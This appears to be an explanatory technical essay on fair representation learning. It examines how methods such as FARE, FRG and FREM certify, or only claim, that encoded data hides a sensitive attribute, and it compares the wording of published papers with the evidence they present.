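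If Z is continuous, this construction can use any number of codes. In the earlier example of interleaved strips, the strips can always be so thin that almost none contains a labelled person. The labels then look like coin flips, as they would if Z and S were independent, even though Z determines S. No test based on the sample alone can distinguish the two cases.

For a one-to-one encoder of continuous data, a finite sample is therefore not enough to show that D is small without further assumptions about the data. D may still be small. The same limit applies to a test of the original data X, because such an encoder leaves D unchanged. Storing numbers with finite precision makes k finite but rarely helps, because even two 32-bit numbers allow far more codes than any sample could cover.

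Fair Normalizing Flows needs accurate density estimates for the same reason. Its output is continuous, so a sample alone cannot rule out thin strips in which one group is more common.

Ordinary mutual information between X and Z is a poor guide to whether a test will work. Suppose 90% of people share one code, in which both groups are equally common, and the other 10% are spread over a billion codes that each belong to one group. Then I(X;Z) is only about 3.5 bits. A sample of 10,000 people would contain about 1,000 of the rare codes, but a new person would almost never have one of them, so an audit would miss that D is 0.1. The chi-squared measure is about a billion, which correctly indicates that the test is unreliable.

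Gitiaux and Rangwala give another example, with infinitely many codes, and incorrectly state that every attacker trained on a finite sample would fail on it. Half of the people in their example share a single code, and an attacker quickly learns the value of S for that code.

### Adding noise to make a test possible

If the chi-squared information is finite within each group, a sample can give a reliable estimate of D. Gitiaux and Rangwala ensure this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the encoder's output. If the output before noise is never further than r from the origin, the best attacker that a sample can produce falls short of D by an average of at most

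2 exp(r²/2σ²) (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled people in the two groups. With 10,000 people in each group, this is 0.07 if r equals σ and 0.30 if r is twice σ. If r is three times σ, the limit is 3.6, which is useless. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, but it requires strong noise.

The noise blurs any pattern much finer than σ, so thin strips can no longer hide a difference between the groups. The noise doesn't have to remove much information about S, because training does that by keeping the measured dependence below a threshold. The noise ensures that this measurement also holds for people outside the sample. In experiments, the certificates held for several kinds of classifier, and Gitiaux and Rangwala found no strong evidence that the noise substantially reduced accuracy on Y.

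### Limiting the number of codes

Jovanović and colleagues make a certificate possible by restricting the encoder. Their method, FARE, uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in the same cell the same representation. An attacker can then only choose a guess for each cell, and the producer can estimate how common each cell is in each group.

A simple certificate of this type shows how the restriction helps. Fix the encoder, then measure the statistical distance on n new people from each group. For k cells there are 2ᵏ possible sets of cells, and each set corresponds to one decision rule. Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error for each rule. Allowing for all of the rules at once gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

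D ≤ measured D + √(2(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n)

With 10,000 people per group and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.03 for 4 cells, 0.12 for 100 and 0.37 for 1,000. More cells can preserve more information for users but make the certificate looser. The certificate covers every attacker that uses only Z, including attackers nobody has trained, provided the new people come from the same population as future ones.

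A certificate of this kind also works for a one-to-one encoder if X has few values. Having few codes makes D measurable, but D can still be large. For the four districts, the certificate would correctly give a distance close to 0.6.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) compared FARE with its new method, FRG, and five older methods. FARE kept the parity gap within the target with high probability on every dataset tested. But its certificates were often several times larger than the target, and it gave the same certificate for several different targets.

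### A high-confidence test with a trained attacker

FRG, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, lets the producer choose the largest acceptable parity gap ε and the acceptable probability of error δ. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into a large part for training and a smaller part for testing.
2. Use the training part to find an encoder that keeps as much information about X as possible and seems likely to pass the test.
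3. Train a new attacker to predict S from that encoder's output.
4. On the testing part, pair people from the two groups, compare the attacker's guesses and calculate an upper confidence limit on the parity gap.
5. Release the encoder if the limit is at most ε. Otherwise, return no encoder.

Suppose the test uses 1,000 pairs, δ is 0.1, and the attacker guesses S = 1 for 52.5% of one group and 47.5% of the other. The measured gap is 0.05 and the upper limit is about 0.087, so the encoder passes if ε is 0.1 but not if it is 0.08. A producer whose encoder fails should not keep testing new encoders on the same people, because one would eventually pass by luck.

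The theorem behind FRG assumes the best possible attacker. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they use a trained neural network instead. The confidence limit therefore accounts for sampling error in this network's score but does not cover stronger attackers. For example, if the attacker can use only one cut-off on the 1,000 interleaved strips, the upper limit from 10,000 pairs would typically be about 0.02, even though D is 1. FRG is a much more careful audit than a single accuracy score, but it has not proved a limit on every attacker.

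Luo and colleagues prefer a trained attacker because they found the available theoretical upper bounds too loose to be useful. In experiments on three datasets, they trained each method on 20 random training sets with δ = 0.1. FRG kept the parity gap within ε at least 90% of the time and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Most of the six other methods exceeded ε more often, especially when ε was small or the user tried to predict S.

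The method by Gupta and colleagues was among those that failed. It could meet the target on the validation data and still miss it on the test data, which shows why the final test needs data from new people. However, 20 runs are too few to confirm a failure rate below 10%, because even with no failures the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 14%.

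## How fair representation papers word their claims

Researchers usually describe their goal as removing information about S. Many then test something weaker, such as whether a few attackers fail to predict S, but still describe the result as removing information. A producer who picks a method from its abstract may expect more protection than the experiments support.

### Obfuscating and removing in one sentence

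*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes its goal as both obfuscation and removal. It seeks a representation that encodes the data well but "obfuscates aspects of it, removing any information about membership" in the protected group.

Their encoder has K prototypes, which are points in the same space as the data. For each person, it computes K probabilities, M₁ to M_K, which are higher for closer prototypes. Training penalises the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype, summed over all prototypes. Other loss terms reward reconstructing X and predicting Y.

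If the producer draws one prototype at random from these probabilities and publishes only its number, the penalised sum is exactly 2D. On the Adult test data, the largest difference for any single prototype was 0.0027. With ten prototypes, D would be at most 0.0135, and the best attacker's balanced accuracy at most 50.7%. Zemel and colleagues conclude that S has been "essentially forgotten", which fairly describes the drawn prototype.

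But when they reused the representation for a new task, they passed on the whole vector of probabilities. Equal averages don't guarantee that this vector is independent of S. Suppose there are two prototypes and two equally large groups. Everyone with S = 1 has probabilities (0.5, 0.5), while half of the people with S = 0 have (0.9, 0.1) and the other half have (0.1, 0.9). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the drawn prototype is independent of S, but the vector determines S exactly.

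Their attacker could not have detected this, because it was a linear predictor trained on the vector, and equal group means are enough to defeat such a predictor, by the same argument as for LEACE. Zemel and colleagues warn that the result "is specific to the method of predicting S". They also say that equal treatment of the groups "follows from the linear classification approach", although in their introduction they promise to "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

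Even a linear classifier can violate parity once a bank applies a cut-off to its scores. In the example, the average score is 0.5 in both groups, but a bank that uses M₁ as a credit score and approves everyone above 0.6 accepts half of the people with S = 0 and nobody with S = 1.

The vector may also retain nearly everything in X. Because the distances are squared, the squared terms in x cancel in the logarithm of M₁/M₂, leaving a linear function of x. If the encoder used the same feature weights for every group, the vector would be equivalent to at most K − 1 linear combinations of the features, and in a finite dataset such combinations rarely give two different records the same values. Zemel and colleagues instead gave each group its own weights. Their encoder therefore takes S as an input, so the data processing inequality no longer applies and the vector could reveal more about S than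 X does.

### A mutual information goal and one adversary

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2016) and *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie and colleagues, 2017) both have titles that pair an outcome, censoring or invariance, with a training method that does not guarantee it. In the FairNF paper, Cerrato and colleagues describe "information removal" as the common theme of this literature and define perfect invariance as zero mutual information between the representation and S.

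The connection between the goal and the method depends on an ideal adversary. Madras and colleagues build on the game used to train generative adversarial networks, in which one network maximises a quantity that the other minimises. If the adversary in such a game is the best possible and the groups are equally large, the quantity measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' distributions, which in this case equals I(Z;S).

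A trained adversary recovers only part of the information that Z carries about S, so its success gives a lower bound on I(Z;S). An experiment with such an adversary supports the claim that the training adversary failed, but a claim about mutual information needs further evidence.

Simai and colleagues make the same objection. They list Edwards and Storkey among earlier work on fair representations, much of it adversarial, and warn that "adversarial invariance alone does not guarantee concept removal", because a classifier trained afterwards may still recover the attribute.

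### Bounds in the other direction

In their 2018 paper, *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer and colleagues replaced the adversary with an upper bound on I(Z;S), which they minimised. Song and colleagues also control I(Z;S) through a bound. A valid upper bound is a better basis for the word "remove" than adversarial training, because if the bound falls to zero, I(Z;S) must too.

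If the training loss leaves out the entropy of X within each group, a falling loss shows that the bound on the information about S is falling, but not how large it is. To claim that little information about S remains, the producer has to add that entropy back and report the bound in bits, measured on people who were not in the training data.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) returned to using an adversary and made a stronger claim. Their abstract describes representations that are "statistically indistinguishable between protected groups". Read literally, this means that D is zero and no test could tell the groups apart. A minimax game between two finite networks does not establish that. An experiment can support the weaker claim that their adversary could not distinguish the groups.

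### Acknowledging that the information stays

A few papers state the invariance result outright, as Cerrato and colleagues do for FairNF. Yet their abstract reports that the algorithm "achieves stronger invariance w.r.t. the sensitive attribute". They define invariance in terms of mutual information, and under that definition a bijection can't make a representation more invariant than the original data. In the reported result, "invariance" instead refers to the lower scores of three attackers.

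In their 2024 review, Cerrato and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two standards for judging a method. "Fair allocation" requires the final decisions to meet a fairness measure. "Invariant representations" requires Z to be independent of S, in which case the producer may safely distribute Z to any user. They add that, in practice, researchers may evaluate independence by training a classifier to predict S. This test provides one of the weakest kinds of evidence for independence, which is the strongest claim in the field.

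The same review contains a warning that applies to many experiments: "invariance in the mutual information does not imply invariance in its estimation".

### A falling estimate as proof of removal

Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, propose FREM, a method for attributes such as age. For each value of S, it uses the MMD to compare the distribution of Z among people with similar values to the distribution of Z in the whole population. Training minimises a loss for predicting Y plus a constant λ times the average of these distances.

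In an appendix, they plot the estimated mutual information between Z and S against λ. The estimate falls as λ rises, which they say "amply demonstrates that the information of S is being successfully removed from Z". Whether the fall demonstrates this depends on the encoder and the estimator.

On the two tabular datasets, the encoder has two layers of 50 units. It takes 101 inputs on Adult, where the sensitive attribute S is age, and 121 on a dataset about crime in US communities, where S is the share of residents who are black. The activation function, SELU, is strictly increasing, so it never maps two different values to the same one. The second weight matrix is square and almost certainly has full rank. But the first matrix reduces 101 or 121 numbers to 50, so the encoder cannot be one-to-one on the whole input space.

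The encoder could easily be one-to-one on the data, though. Adult has 45,222 records, and a random matrix with 50 outputs would give every distinct record a different output. Training could change this, but the penalty can become small without any two records receiving exactly the same output. If no records merge at any value of λ, the true I(Z;S) is constant. Counting collisions in the trained encoder's output would be an easy way to check whether any do.

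Kong and colleagues present similar plots for two datasets from a Slovak social network. The encoders for these datasets are graph networks, which combine each person's data with their contacts' data, so they would need a separate check.

They estimated mutual information with mutual_info_regression, a function from the Python library scikit-learn. It returns a separate estimate for each of the 50 coordinates, not one for all of them together. A test in Debian's *test_mutual_info.py*, for example, gives the function three columns of data and ranks the three values it returns. The documentation for *sklearn.feature_selection.mutual_info_classif*, the equivalent function for discrete attributes, also describes the output as an estimate "between each feature and the target", in nats.

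Kong and colleagues do not say how they turned 50 values into one. An average, a sum or a maximum would miss information that lies only in combinations of coordinates. For example, let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let S be the part of Z₁ + Z₂ after the decimal point. If Z₁ is 0.7 and Z₂ is 0.6, S is 0.3. Each coordinate alone is independent of S, so the function should return values close to zero for both, but the two together determine S exactly.

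Another of their checks has the same limitation. They plot three randomly chosen coordinates of Z for communities in five bands of S and show that the bands look more alike in these coordinates than in three of the original features.

They also tested the estimator's stability by resampling the test data 1,000 times. For FREM on the crime data, the estimates averaged 0.076 nats with a standard deviation of 0.004. This test covered the information in the model's single-number predictions rather than in Z. It checked whether the estimate is repeatable, but not whether it is accurate. The corresponding estimate in their main comparison is 0.022 nats, less than a third of that average. The two figures may come from different models or splits of the data. Resampling also creates duplicate records, which tend to raise estimates based on nearest neighbours.

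The estimates for predictions are also evidence against complete removal. On Adult, predictions from an ordinary model contained an estimated 0.396 nats (0.57 bits) of information about age, compared with 0.175 nats (0.25 bits) with FREM. FREM's predictions are computed from Z, so by the data processing inequality Z must contain at least as much information about age as they do. If the estimate is roughly right, a good deal of information remained at that setting. The result was better on the crime data, where the estimate fell from 0.346 to 0.022 nats.

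The plots show that individual coordinates of Z became less informative about S, however the 50 values were summarised. This is some evidence that S will be harder for simple models to use. The plots don't show how much information about S the whole representation contains.

### Removed or merely harder to recover

By 2026, Simai and colleagues were explicitly criticizing earlier nonlinear erasure methods for leaving it uncertain "whether the attribute is removed or merely harder to recover".

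One fair representation paper limits its theorem to representations that meet certain ideal conditions, and states that training "is not guaranteed to reach the ideal population conditions". It presents the low scores of its attackers separately, as empirical results.

They are less careful when they say that their method addresses the lack of guarantees in earlier work. The theorem assumes that Z is independent of S, so it cannot show that a trained encoder has achieved this, and they found some remaining dependence in their tests on tweets. The uncertainty they identify in other methods therefore applies to theirs too, though theirs may leak less information about S.

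### The case for a weaker target

Researchers can reasonably use the word "remove" in an introduction, because introductions usually state a goal and many training objectives reach their minimum at independence. Papers can accurately say that a method *targets* independence even if the trained encoder falls short, but "remove" becomes a problem when they use it to describe the result.

A stronger defence is that the producer may not need to remove the sensitive information. When the producer knows what models people will train, limiting usable information can be enough, and a guarantee for those models can be more useful than a loose bound for every model. Zemel and colleagues had such a setting in mind, in which an impartial party builds the representation and a vendor may only map it to outcomes.

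Kong and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. They measure unfairness as the average gap between the mean prediction at a given value of S and the mean prediction overall. For any predictor in a chosen family, they show that

gap ≤ FREM's distance + 2κ

where κ is the largest error in approximating a predictor from this family by one of the functions that define the distance. The bound is informative only if κ is small. In their discussion, they accept that the results "would be only valid for smooth prediction models". This is much more precise than the claim in the appendix, and it tells a producer which users the guarantee covers.

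Kong and colleagues also consider a version that uses the Wasserstein distance. If the prediction never changes more than L times as fast as its input, the gap is at most L times the distance. With a distance of 0.01, a predictor with L = 1 has a gap of at most 0.01. With L = 100, the limit is 1, which does not constrain predictions between 0 and 1. A user can reach such values of L without bad intent, for instance by rescaling the coordinates of Z before training.

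The weaker target is therefore defensible if the paper names the family of predictors and the producer can hold users to it.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table lists four claims that papers often express with the same words, from the strongest to the most specific.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Z is independent of S | A proof that uses the true distribution of X and S, as in the district example. A sample can only support a limit on D. | An estimate of I(Z;S), HSIC or MMD close to zero |
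| No attacker exceeds a stated balanced accuracy | An upper limit on D with a confidence level, based on few codes, sufficient noise, or density estimates with a known error | Any number of trained attackers that failed |
| The tested attackers fail | The types of attacker, their preprocessing and training data, their scores on new people with confidence intervals, and their scores on X | The score of the adversary used in training |
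| Decisions are equal across groups | The rate of positive decisions in each group on new people, for a named classifier and cut-off | Equal average scores, or parity for a different classifier |

The claim about FREM is flawed because it states the first row's conclusion on evidence weaker than the third row requires. An accurate version would be: "As λ increases, the average estimated mutual information between S and each of the 50 coordinates of Z falls. We have not measured the information in combinations of coordinates or checked whether the encoder merges any records, so I(Z;S) itself may be unchanged." The word "average" is a guess that Kong and colleagues would have to confirm or correct.
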